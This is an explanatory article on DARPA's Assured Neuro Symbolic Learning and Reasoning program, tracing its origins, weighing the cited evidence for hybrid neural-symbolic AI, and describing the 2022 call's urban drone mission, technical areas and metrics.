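# DARPA's ANSR program: its origins, its rationale and the 2022 call for proposals

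## How the program came about

Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) is a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. The program aims to find out whether artificial intelligence that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning can be trustworthy enough to run autonomous military systems. DARPA's Information Innovation Office opened the program on June 1, 2022, by posting a call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), numbered HR001122S0039. In a press release two days later, DARPA (2022) named Sandeep Neema as program manager.

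Most DARPA programs begin with one person's idea. Program managers propose research programs in consultation with outside researchers and then run them, as Windham explains in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*. They generally stay three to five years, according to DARPA's *Commitment to Small Businesses*. *Program Management at DARPA* (Jackel, 2019) describes the steps from a former program manager's experience. The manager develops the idea with the head of an office, who coaches the manager for a briefing, and the agency's director decides. After that decision, DARPA publishes a broad agency announcement (BAA), a public call that describes a research problem and invites proposals. For ANSR, the public record includes the argument DARPA published but not its internal deliberations, so outsiders cannot tell who objected or which alternatives Neema considered and dropped.

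A drone that must cross a city without hitting buildings illustrates the program's terms. Its makers could collect thousands of camera images, mark the buildings in them, and use a neural network, which is a layered set of calculations with many adjustable numbers. They would adjust the numbers until the network's output matched the marks, and nobody would write down what a building looks like. Neural networks cope well with messy images, but nobody can tell from the numbers how the network will respond to a glass tower unlike any in the examples.

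The makers could instead use symbolic reasoning. They would write explicit statements (a map, equations for how tightly the drone can turn, and a rule against flying within ten meters of a wall) and have a program draw conclusions from them. Engineers can inspect such rules and sometimes prove things about them, but the rules are little use if the drone cannot distinguish a wall from a shadow. Assurance is the evidence and argument that the drone will stay at least ten meters from walls.

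### Trust as the obstacle

DARPA began its 2022 ANSR announcement with a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. In November 2014, the Pentagon's acquisition chief had asked the board what stood in the way of wider use of autonomy. The Defense Science Board (2016) wanted the military to adopt more autonomy quickly, since adversaries had access to the same technology. It called trust "core to DoD's success in broader adoption of autonomy" and saw distrust as an obstacle to something the military needed.

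The Board asked that designers make a system trustworthy for its intended missions, and that the people using it be able to tell whether it was still working within its competence and act if it was not. Learning makes both harder because, the Board warned, the checks a machine passes before deployment will no longer be adequate once it has changed with experience. War adds to the difficulty, since a company can often arrange a site to suit its robots, while soldiers must take the terrain as they find it, with an enemy trying to deceive the sensors. The Board concluded that without trust, the military would adopt autonomous systems only in extreme cases, such as missions it could not otherwise perform.

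In the study's chapter on trust, the Board recommended continuous testing, simulation throughout a system's life, and red teams, which are independent groups that attack a design as an adversary would. It did not call for a new kind of algorithm in that chapter. The study is therefore a much better explanation for the word "assured" in ANSR's title than for "neuro symbolic."

### Three waves of AI

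The case for combining the two kinds of AI was being made in DARPA's Information Innovation Office years before the office issued the ANSR call. John Launchbury became the office's director in September 2015. In Galois' *John Launchbury*, he recalls that he began speaking of "three waves" of AI that year, partly to put the office's research into context.

Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the full account. Launchbury's first wave was handcrafted knowledge. His example is tax software, in which experts turn the tax code into rules and a computer works through their consequences. Such systems reason well within their domain, but they cannot learn and they perceive poorly. No vehicle got further than eight miles in DARPA's 2004 desert race for driverless cars, partly because the vision software could not tell a dark rock from a shadow. Teams then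 turned to machine learning, and five cars finished the following year. This second wave, statistical learning, produced systems that perceive well but barely reason.

Launchbury called second-wave systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable." In one of his examples, an image classifier recognizes a panda. An engineer then adds a distortion that people cannot see, and the classifier labels the picture a gibbon with 99% certainty. Launchbury argued that neither wave would be enough on its own and that researchers had to combine them. In the third wave, which he named contextual adaptation, systems would build explanatory models of the world and reason with them.

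In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a multi-year investment of more than $2 billion in new and existing programs, to fund this scheme (DARPA, 2018). The agency faulted second-wave systems for needing large amounts of good training data, adapting poorly to change and offering few guarantees of performance.

It is hard to establish how directly any of this led to ANSR. The introduction to the 2022 announcement contains much the same diagnosis but no mention of the three waves or AI Next. Launchbury's third wave was also very broad, covering machines that explain their answers and machines that learn handwriting from one or two examples.

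### Assured Autonomy

A more definite predecessor of ANSR is Assured Autonomy, a DARPA program that the announcement names. Neema launched it in August 2017, and DARPA (2017) cited the Defense Science Board's study as a reason for it. Safety standards were a problem because they assumed a human operator and a machine that stops changing once it enters service. Testing alone could not solve this. In *Assured Autonomy*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, Neema (2017) cited a RAND Corporation estimate that traditional testing would take 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion.

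Neema illustrated the problem with two electronic brakes. Engineers could assure the safety of a brake that a driver operates, but not of one that a camera and a trained network operate to avoid collisions. Giving up learning was not a solution either. In C4ISRNET's *DARPA wants self piloted vehicles to drive smarter* (2017), Neema argued that military systems must work in uncertain surroundings and so have to construct their own behaviors.

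The program's goal was "continual assurance." DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines this as provisional assurance that engineers give when they design a system, then monitor and update as the system and its environment change. Neema planned three phases, of 18, 15 and 15 months. His illustrative targets included a thousandfold cut in the number of physical trials, from a baseline of between 10,000 and 100,000. He was still in charge at the end of the first phase, but by May 2022 *Assured Autonomy* (2022), from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), listed William Martin as project lead.

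In the ANSR announcement, DARPA credited the program with verification tools, monitors with recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. The best-documented result, from the verification work, concerns TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing feeds a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its angle to it. A hand-written controller then steers the aircraft.

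*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates varied scenes, runs each in a simulator and checks the outcome against a requirement written in formal logic. The aircraft started up to 8 meters from the centerline. It had to come within 1.5 meters of the line within ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. TaxiNet met this requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs with random weather, times of day and starting positions. In 9.1% of runs, the aircraft left the runway.

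The researchers then found that TaxiNet failed in the dim early morning and about 1,450 meters along the runway, where a second runway crosses it and the markings disappear. The aircraft's own shadow also caused errors on clear afternoons, even though the picture was bright. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results went away. When they gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate, it passed every case that had failed before. All the faults therefore lay in the network, so they retrained it on training sets the same size as the original.

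| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on varied new images | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on new images spread more evenly over conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

This is a large improvement, but one run in seven still failed. Fremont and colleagues judged that "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system," but noted that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

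Runtime monitors deal with the failures that remain. They watch a learned component in operation and hand control to a safer system when its inputs or behavior look wrong. Collins Aerospace and its partners added a monitor to Boeing's taxiing system, introduced a simulated defect in the learned component, and showed the monitor intervening. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a live exercise with a small aircraft, in which the safety software routed it around an obstacle and stopped it when something obscured the camera feed. Other teams worked with a military ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle. DARPA gave no failure rates for these demonstrations, so they show that the methods can work but not how often.

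An assurance case ties such evidence together in a structured argument, with a main claim at the top (the aircraft will not run off the side of the runway), narrower claims beneath it, and evidence under each. Engineers usually write one before a system enters service, and it can become invalid if the system later learns. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) therefore added the probability that a taxiing aircraft is within 2 meters of the centerline, which a computer can recalculate during use. Their statistical model combines the camera image, the network's estimates and the aircraft's recent positions, and gives the image less weight when it looks unlike the training data. The system could intervene when this probability falls. Asaadi and colleagues left updating the assurance case itself to later work.

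### Two gaps

DARPA explained in the ANSR announcement why existing methods were not enough. Engineers had become better at finding defects in learned components, but the only repair was retraining, which might not remove the defect. Monitoring and recovery kept a vehicle safe, but the vehicle failed at its mission when the fallback took over too often.

The TaxiNet study illustrates the repair problem. An engineer can fix ordinary software by changing the faulty line of code, but a network has no such line to change. Retraining on varied images fixed TaxiNet's trouble with clouds and time of day, but not with the runway crossing. Fremont and colleagues then raised the share of training images taken around the crossing from 20% to 50%. The aircraft now rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed by several meters, and it tracked the centerline less well elsewhere. In another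 attempt, they took the network that had scored 82% and trained it further with 20% more images, all from the crossing, and its success rate fell to 73%.

I would not be safe to conclude from this that retraining cannot work.

*Correction: the sentence above should read "It would not be safe to conclude from this that retraining cannot work."*

Adding the same number of images from varied conditions raised the rate to 85%, and Fremont and colleagues suspected that larger training sets would help further. The study shows that retraining has unpredictable results, and DARPA claimed little more than that.

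The fallback problem comes from the way engineers build such systems. In the usual design, known as Simplex, a capable controller runs the vehicle until a decision module finds that it is about to endanger the system, and a simpler baseline controller then takes over. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies balancing safety and performance as a key difficulty in designing that switch. The fallback does not have to do the same job as the controller it replaces, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to the design. For example, stopping an aircraft whenever its camera view looks strange keeps it safe but may prevent it from ever reaching the end of the runway.

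DARPA blamed the frequent fallbacks on the brittleness of machine learning but gave no figures for how often they happened. Later evidence suggests that the monitor can contribute too. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes adding a safe fallback to robot controllers that had learned by trial and error. The robot could use imperfect controllers safely, but its average speed dropped, partly because the estimate of the safe region was too cautious and the fallback took over sooner than it needed to. A better estimate would recover some of that speed without changing the learned controller. DARPA chose to work on the learned component itself, by building symbolic knowledge into it.

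### Neema and the 2022 launch

That choice fits Neema's background. He joined DARPA from Vanderbilt University's Institute for Software Integrated Systems in July 2016, a month after the Defense Science Board issued its study. An early DARPA staff page, *Dr. Sandeep Neema*, listed his interests as cyber physical systems (machines under software control), model-based design, distributed real-time systems and mobile software, but not AI. He had already worked on several DARPA programs, including Adaptive Vehicle Make and Model-based Integration of Embedded Systems.

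In model-based design, engineers describe a machine in mathematical models that they can simulate and check before they build it. In his 2017 slides, Neema described the approach as applicable only to systems that do not learn, in well-understood environments. Assured Autonomy tried to extend such checking to learned components. ANSR instead sought learned components with a symbolic part that engineers could check. This reading is an inference from Neema's career and the published documents, since he has not publicly explained how the idea took shape.

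A later biography, also titled *Dr. Sandeep Neema*, adds AI and machine learning to his interests and credits him with conceiving, developing and managing Assured Autonomy, Symbiotic Design of Cyber Physical Systems and ANSR. Neema left DARPA in September 2022, after ANSR proposals were due on July 26 but before January 5, 2023, the start date DARPA had told bidders to budget for.

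## Why DARPA wanted learning and symbolic reasoning combined

Instead of starting ANSR in 2022, DARPA could have relied on ever larger networks trained on more data, or on systems that engineers write by hand and can check. There were serious arguments for both, and the case for a hybrid depends on the weaknesses of each.

### The case for larger networks

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known argument for scale. Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power work best in the end, because computation keeps getting cheaper. If researchers assume that computing power is fixed, adding human knowledge looks like one of the few ways to improve a program, but far more computing power becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Sutton's examples include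 chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision (Matuschak, *Rich Sutton*).

*The bitter lesson of AI research* reproduces a passage in which Sutton also opposed building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries. He argued that the complexity of such things is endless, so researchers should build only methods that can discover it. His argument, made three years before ANSR opened, comes close to objecting directly to the program, because maps, equations of motion and lists of object types are the sort of content he wanted researchers to leave out.

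In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, training data and computing power grow. A laboratory could therefore estimate how much a larger model would improve before paying to train it. The history of machine translation also supported the case for scale. Rules written by grammar experts once beat statistical methods for Urdu, Arabic and Malay, but deep learning has since overtaken both, as Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) recount in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*.

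DARPA objected that neural networks generalize poorly, reach their answers in ways people cannot see, and break when conditions change or an adversary interferes. It also objected to how much data and computing power they need. Military users are usually short of data and cannot count on large cloud computers, yet their systems have to work in places they were not trained for. This last objection would still matter even if larger models trained on more data solved the other problems.

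### The case for hand-built systems

Engineers had long built autonomous vehicles from if-then rules, state machines (diagrams of what a system does in each situation and what makes it switch) and equations of motion. DARPA praised this approach because engineers can reuse the parts, analyze them with mature tools and prove things about them. It claimed that such proofs have hardened critical systems against cyberattack, citing "Steal This Drone," a 2021 activity at the DEF CON hacking conference.

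Expert knowledge also saves computation. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for cancer in X-rays. If radiologists tell it which features matter, it learns quickly from little data. Its progress stalls if they leave out an important feature, and a flexible network with enough data and computing power can then overtake it.

DARPA similarly objected that hand-written rules cope badly with raw sensor data and don't cover situations their writers did not foresee. The problem is most extreme for common sense. Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge, had millions of concepts and tens of millions of rules, but DARPA judged it inadequate for many real tasks. That judgment is plausible, but DARPA cited only a 1995 article by Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, to support it and named no task on which Cyc had failed.

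### How well the cited studies support the objections to networks

DARPA cited *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) to support its claim that networks generalize poorly. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labeled pictures, using the same sources and repeating the original selection process as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

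The models ranked almost the same on the new tests as on the old ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Ordinary progress was therefore narrowing the gap between old and new scores, so a supporter of scale could cite the same study.

Much of the ImageNet drop also came from the way Recht and colleagues chose their pictures. They asked at least ten online workers whether each picture matched its label, then picked new pictures with the same level of agreement as the old ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) compares the problem to flipping coins. If you flip a pile of fair coins ten times each and keep those that always land heads, they look like two-headed coins until you flip them again. Similarly, some of the new pictures had scored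 well by luck and were harder to recognize than their scores suggested. Engstrom and colleagues measured agreement again with 40 workers per picture and corrected for the bias, which left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. Pictures that show several objects may also account for some of the drop, as Anzaku et al. (2024) note in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*.

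Engstrom and colleagues published their correction two years before the ANSR call, but DARPA cited only the original study. That study was an odd choice anyway, because DARPA was worried about unfamiliar environments and Recht and colleagues had tried to change as little as possible. The article by Thompson and colleagues, which DARPA cited for another purpose, contains better evidence. It describes work by Andrei Barbu of MIT and others in which recognition accuracy nearly halved when familiar objects appeared in different poses.

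DARPA also wrote that theoretical work had shown the weakness against adversarial examples to be fundamental. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer, like the panda picture that was classified as a gibbon. The claim comes from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which treats a picture with *n* values between 0 and 1 as a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. When the cube has very many dimensions, nearly every point in a region that fills at most half of it lies close to the region's edge. A small change is therefore enough to move most pictures across the edge into another class.

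Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class's pictures anywhere in the cube, with U = 1 if they are spread evenly. For a random picture from the class, the classifier is either wrong already or becomes wrong after a change of length at most ε, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is more than 99.9%. A change of length 1 is small, since the diagonal of the cube for a CIFAR-10 picture is about 55. But when U exceeds about 3,400, the formula guarantees nothing for changes of length 1.

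DARPA's wording was too strong, because the result holds only under certain conditions. The pictures must not be too concentrated in one part of the cube, and the classifier must give a label to every possible input. The result also depends on how large a change the attacker may make and how one measures it. The guarantee is much weaker if the limit applies to each pixel separately. Real pictures are concentrated, because neighboring pixels tend to be alike. Nobody knows their exact distribution, and Shafahi and colleagues called the question in their title "ill-posed."

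The theorem is also a problem for DARPA's argument because it covers every classifier, with or without a neural network. A hybrid that labels single pictures would face the same limit. It could decline to label strange pictures, but an attacker could then make it decline often. Later theory is more encouraging. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies a small region that is well separated from the others, although they had no general method for finding it. They also showed that, for data with one simple kind of structure, a classifier that uses that structure can offer stronger guarantees in some cases. This fits DARPA's general idea, though not the work DARPA cited.

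DARPA's argument about cost relied on Thompson and colleagues, who had collected data from more than 1,000 papers. Their fuller study, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), found that performance depended on computing power in all five applications it covered. In theory, improving performance by a factor of *k* takes at least *k*⁴ times as much computation, but image classification had needed about *k*⁹, so halving the error took roughly 500 times as much. On that trend, training a network to a 5% error rate on ImageNet would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

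Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to follow the trend that far. They thought researchers would find cheaper methods or give up, and that the gap between *k*⁴ and *k*⁹ might leave room for better algorithms. Their figure estimates the cost of using the methods of the time and does not show that networks cannot improve.

The rising cost of computation weakens Sutton's argument, which relied on computation getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2018, the error of leading image classifiers halved while the computation they used grew a thousandfold. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase. The rest came from using more processors or running them for longer, which cost more money.

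The military might not have to pay to train a network from scratch, since it could adapt one that a company had already trained. The shortage of data is harder to overcome, because nobody has thousands of labeled pictures of an enemy's new vehicle.

### DARPA's hypotheses and its definition of trustworthy

DARPA offered two hypotheses about why networks have these limits. One is that they cannot take in background knowledge, such as a street map or the fact that trucks do not pass through walls. The other is that they treat each data set as unrelated to the rest, although a single cause often produces many observations. For example, if a truck drives behind a building and a truck comes out ten seconds later, they are probably the same truck, and an observer can use its speed to predict when it will reappear.

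The cited studies did not test either hypothesis. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images, and the limits that Shafahi and colleagues found come from geometry. DARPA fairly presented its explanation as something for the program to investigate.

The announcement defines a system as trustworthy if it has three properties:

- It is robust both to changes that are realistic in its field and to deliberate attack.
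- An assurance framework supports it, by producing different kinds of evidence and analyzing them for safety and risk.
- It is predictable with respect to a specification and to models of "fitness," a term DARPA did not explain.

None of this requires symbolic reasoning, so an ordinary neural network could qualify if it passed. The requirement for a specification may be the hardest to meet. DARPA described trust informally as confidence that a system can perform an "underspecified task," but engineers can check predictability only against something they have written down. Writing a specification is easy for "stay ten meters from walls" but much harder for "find out who in this neighborhood is a threat."

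### The training loop

DARPA sketched one way in which a system could learn a symbolic description of its data alongside a network. It called the sketch notional and left bidders free to do something else. The steps are:

1. Adjust the network's numbers so that it fits the data better, as in ordinary training.
2. Search for a combination of building blocks from the field, such as equations or pieces of a program, that reproduces the data.
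3. Combine the result with the network and measure how well the two together fit the data.
4. Repeat until the symbolic description stops changing.

Suppose a camera records a heavy ball falling from a tall tower. Measured at half-second intervals, the ball has dropped 1.3, 4.8, 11.2 and 19.5 meters, and the task is to predict the drop after five seconds. A network can fit these four readings closely, but they do not determine its output for a time outside the training data. If it continues at the average speed of the last half-second, it will predict about 69 meters.

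The search then tries formulas. A formula with distance proportional to time misses the last reading by more than 3 meters. One with distance proportional to time squared, with a constant of 4.9, comes within 0.2 meters of every reading. In the next round, the formula makes the main prediction, and the network learns only the small remaining errors, which might come from the camera. The search runs again, finds the same formula, and the loop ends. The formula predicts about 122 meters after five seconds, which is right if air resistance is negligible.

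Suppose air resistance matters, and the object's speed would level off at 50 meters per second. After two seconds the object is only half a meter behind the formula's prediction, but after five seconds it is about 16 meters behind. If the search has no building block for air resistance, the loop can settle on the wrong formula. The network learned its correction from the first two seconds, so it may not correct the later error. The hybrid therefore predicts well only if someone has supplied the right building blocks and the data are good enough to identify them. Still, an engineer can read the formula and notice that air resistance is missing, which isn't possible with a list of network weights.

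In use, the system would similarly alternate between the network and the symbolic part until it reached an answer consistent with both. DARPA expected engineers to check the symbolic part against a specification. However, a proof about the symbolic part does not cover the whole system unless something also limits what the network can add.

### Two results that DARPA cited as grounds for confidence

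*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents Revel, a system designed to prevent accidents during the training phase of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Revel pairs a neural network with a shield, a simple symbolic controller that a computer can prove safe. The proof identifies a set of safe states that a vehicle cannot leave while the shield is in control, even in the worst case that a model of the environment allows. Before the network acts, Revel checks whether every possible outcome of the action lies within that set. If not, the shield acts instead.

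This resembles the Simplex design, but Revel updates its shield as the network learns. It periodically searches for a new, provably safe shield that imitates the network as closely as possible. In a cruise control task, a car with a fixed shield slowed down first, while Revel's car closed the gap to the car ahead more quickly and braked later, without a collision. This result directly addresses DARPA's complaint that fallbacks take over too often.

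Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten simulated tasks, including driving, avoiding obstacles and swinging up a pendulum. Two standard learning methods, one of them designed for safety, each broke the safety limits in eight of the ten. Revel's proofs ruled out such violations as long as the model of the environment was correct. On seven tasks, Revel performed about as well as the ordinary learning method or better, and it beat a fixed shield on four. However, computing new shields took an average of 87% of the training time on all but the two simplest tasks.

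DARPA wrote that this approach stays crash-free "in an unknown environment," but Anderson and colleagues did not test that. They built a worst-case model of each environment by hand and gave it to the learner, and they named the fixed model as a limitation. DARPA may have been thinking of *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Revel builds on. That paper tested simulated racing cars on tracks they had not trained on. The symbolic form may not explain why those cars coped with new tracks, since *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) found that most neural networks trained to drive more slowly also did.

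The other result, on perception, comes from *3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021), which estimated the position and orientation of household objects from a color picture with depth measurements. The program starts with an estimate from a neural network called DenseFusion, works out what depth picture that arrangement would produce, compares it with the real one, and revises the arrangement. It also takes into account that objects often rest flat against one another. DARPA reported accuracy 30 to 40% above the baseline "in several cases," which is fair. On 2,949 real pictures of 21 kinds of object, with a tolerance of half a centimeter, accuracy rose by 30 points or more for four kinds and fell below that of DenseFusion alone for three.

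| Object | 3DP3, within 0.5 cm | DenseFusion, within 0.5 cm | 3DP3, within 2 cm | DenseFusion, within 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | 75% | 20% | 99% | 98% |
| Bowl | 93% | 50% | 96% | 94% |
| Large clamp | 68% | 25% | 79% | 79% |
| Pudding box | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Mug | 89% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Tuna can | 81% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Coffee can | 74% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

The advantage almost disappeared with a tolerance of two centimeters. It was larger on 2,000 artificial pictures with unusual viewpoints and stacked or partly hidden objects, though DenseFusion did better in some of those cases. 3DP3 did not start from DenseFusion's estimate for these pictures, so its gains are not evidence that symbolic reasoning repaired a network's errors.

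This work was still far from the mission DARPA had in mind for ANSR, in which a drone would survey a crowded city and report who was there and what they were doing. Gothoskar and colleagues told their program how many objects were in each picture and what they were. A drone would have to count and identify them itself, among people and vehicles that move and may be hiding. 3DP3 also ran about 20 times slower than DenseFusion, which is a serious handicap in flight.

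Revel's tasks were also simpler than a city flight, because Anderson and colleagues could write down the worst that might happen in each small simulated world. That is much harder to do for traffic, wind and pedestrians. Their safety guarantee assumes that the vehicle knows its own position, which Boeing's TaxiNet got wrong. 3DP3 deals with perception but offers no safety guarantee. A drone that flies between buildings by camera would need both, and neither team had tried to combine them.

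## What the 2022 announcement asked for

### The test mission

DARPA's chosen mission for ANSR requires an autonomous aircraft to survey a crowded city where people and vehicles keep moving. A soldier's only task is to mark the area of interest. The aircraft then builds a common operating picture (COP), a shared, regularly updated account of who and what is in the area and what they are doing. The COP must label people and vehicles as friendly, hostile or neutral, and show which routes are safe and which are dangerous.

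In 2022 soldiers did this work themselves, either by going forward or by flying a drone by remote control. The drone only sent back video, so an operator had to watch it, tell fighters from civilians, work out what the fighters were doing, decide where to look next, and steer the drone so that it stayed hidden and did not crash. DARPA objected that this was mentally demanding and kept the operator occupied for the whole flight.

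The aircraft would also carry an "effects payload," meant to shorten the time between sensing something and acting on it. In military usage, an effect is whatever a force does to a target, from radio jamming to destruction, and DARPA did not specify which kind it meant. A "human on-the-loop" would control whether effects were delivered.

That wording is ambiguous. A person on the loop usually supervises a machine that can act by itself and steps in to stop it, but "gate" suggests that nothing happens until the person agrees. Depending on which is meant, a mistaken identification could lead to an attack if nobody catches it in time, or only if the person approves it. Either way, the person would probably be relying on a COP that the same aircraft produced. DARPA cited the payload as the reason the aircraft needed strong guarantees of collision avoidance and mission performance. In its press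 release two days later, DARPA described the mission but left out the payload.

DARPA wanted the COP to label objects and also to give their trajectories, capabilities and even intent, which no single picture shows. A trained network might recognize a parked van, but whether the van is making a delivery or waiting in ambush depends on which street it is in, how long it has been there and who got out. A map and some rules about normal deliveries would help with that, but the system first has to find the van in the video, which is the reason for combining rules with a trained network in a hybrid.

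In *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy*, Keno, Pioch and colleagues (2024) describe a simpler case from the simulator they built for the program. A drone searching a square mile for one blue Chevy Impala may find several, and a description of the right car's surroundings can distinguish it from the others.

DARPA asserted that neither machine learning nor symbolic reasoning could do the mission alone, and that training data would be sparse. The argument is convincing on the need for context but weaker on the need for symbols, because a large network that took the map as another input would be an obvious alternative.

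### The four technical areas

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas (TAs). Teams in TA1, algorithms and architectures, would invent the hybrid methods. They had to cover tasks such as perception, planning and control, and explain how to monitor each algorithm when many run together in one aircraft. DARPA expected them to face three main problems: extracting symbolic knowledge from a trained network's internal numbers, using context to keep adjusting the network, and reasoning back and forth between the symbolic knowledge and the network. They could write the symbolic part in logic, differential equations, state machines, graphs or some other form, but DARPA preferred forms that the TA2 teams' tools could analyze.

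TA2, specification and assurance, would try to prove properties of those algorithms. Its teams had to translate each hybrid into a form that mathematical tools can analyze, then check it against a specification that might change from one mission to the next. DARPA did not expect the proofs to cover everything the aircraft might do, so it asked TA2 to identify "assured regions" and "regions of no-assurance." Assured regions are the conditions under which the analysis establishes that the system meets its specification. In regions of no-assurance, the analysis cannot establish this, although the aircraft may still be safe.

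Take the drone that must stay at least 10 meters from walls. Suppose it plans a path 14 meters from them, and the wind can push it off that path by at most half a meter for each meter per second of wind speed. In a wind of *w* meters per second, it never comes closer than 14 − 0.5*w* meters. The proof therefore holds as long as

14 − 0.5*w* ≥ 10, which means *w* ≤ 8

If commanders expect winds of up to 12 meters per second, the range between 8 and 12 is a region of no assurance. DARPA wanted the assured region to cover as much of the expected mission as possible, and asked for ways to change the specification or the algorithm to achieve this. Relaxing the rule to 8 meters would extend the proof to winds of 12 meters per second, but the guarantee would be weaker. Planning the path 16 meters from walls would keep the original rule, but the drone could then fly only down streets at least 32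 meters wide, instead of 28.

TA2 also had to quantify the remaining risk. Suppose the wind exceeds 8 meters per second on one flight in ten, and the drone comes too close to a wall on one in twenty of those windy flights. It then breaks the rule on 0.5% of all flights. That figure is accurate only if both estimates are. The proof for calmer flights likewise holds only if drift stays within the half-meter limit. Finding a similar limit for the neural part of a hybrid may be TA2's hardest task.

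TA3 teams would supply a vehicle with sensors and basic autonomous navigation, plus a simulated copy with realistic flight dynamics. They would also write the challenge problems for TA1 and provide the data and background knowledge for solving them. The finished system had to reason with information such as maps, mission specifications and rules of engagement. Writing the problems gave TA3 teams a lot of influence over the outcome, because a hybrid will look better on problems that a map or a written rule can settle than on problems that depend entirely on recognizing a blurry shape.

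TA4 would act as a red team against what the others had built, trying to spoof the learned components and find situations in which the assurance claims were false. It would also develop benchmarks, identify the baselines and refine the program's metrics. DARPA acknowledged that trustworthiness is "challenging to quantify" and made measuring it a research topic for TA4, but named two things to look at: whether the system still performs acceptably when events depart from the plan, and whether the assurance evidence makes its behavior transparent and predictable.

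DARPA planned several awards in TA1, at most two each in TA2 and TA3, and one in TA4. Bidders could combine TA1 and TA2 in a single proposal, so the people who designed an algorithm might also argue that it was safe. But a lead contractor in TA3 or TA4 could not work on any other area unless it kept the teams clearly separate. DARPA wanted objective test results, and this rule made it harder for a company to evaluate its own work.

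### How DARPA planned to measure success

In the text of its metrics section, DARPA gave two numerical targets: an "order of magnitude improvement over current baselines" and a loss of performance below 5% when the scene changes. DARPA could use the metrics to decide whether to continue funding the work.

The tenfold target could apply to errors, but not to accuracy. DARPA projected that the best existing systems, given a moderate amount of training data, would recognize objects in pictures and video with 60% accuracy, and ten times that is 600%. Those systems would be wrong 40% of the time. A tenth of that is 4%, so the new system would have to be 96% accurate, which is demanding but not impossible.

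Some of the mission metrics, such as the human effort required and the time from sensing to effect, allow a tenfold gain. Cutting an operator's work from an hour to six minutes would be a tenfold improvement. Others, such as the completeness of the COP, are like accuracy and cannot exceed 100%. If the baseline COP includes half the vehicles in an area, the new one can at most double that number. DARPA's baseline platform was a remotely piloted drone with the best available machine learning, so the autonomous aircraft had to improve on a human pilot with good software.

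For activity recognition, DARPA gave a baseline of "30-40% or less", citing the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*. The best 2020 score in that report is slightly higher, at 42.8%, and comes from a contest using ActivityNet, a large collection of videos of human activities. The task was harder than naming an activity, because systems also had to find when each one started and stopped in 600 hours of unedited video.

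Reducing the errors to a tenth would raise a baseline score of 30 to 40% to 93 or 94%. This estimate is rough because subtracting the score from 100% does not give a true error rate. The contest used mean average precision, which combines how many real instances a system finds with how many false alarms it raises.

Scores for individual activities also varied widely around the average. The 2020 score for rock-paper-scissors was 15.2%, and nine activities were even harder, with drinking coffee the hardest. A drone watching for someone handing over a package would have to recognize a similarly small movement, probably from much farther away.

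AI Index found that the best score on this task had grown by 140% in five years, so it mattered a great deal which year's systems counted as "current." The program did use newer ones. In *NEUSIS*, Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2024) name its original choices as YOLO-World, a neural network that finds objects from a written description, and Fields2Cover, a route planner.

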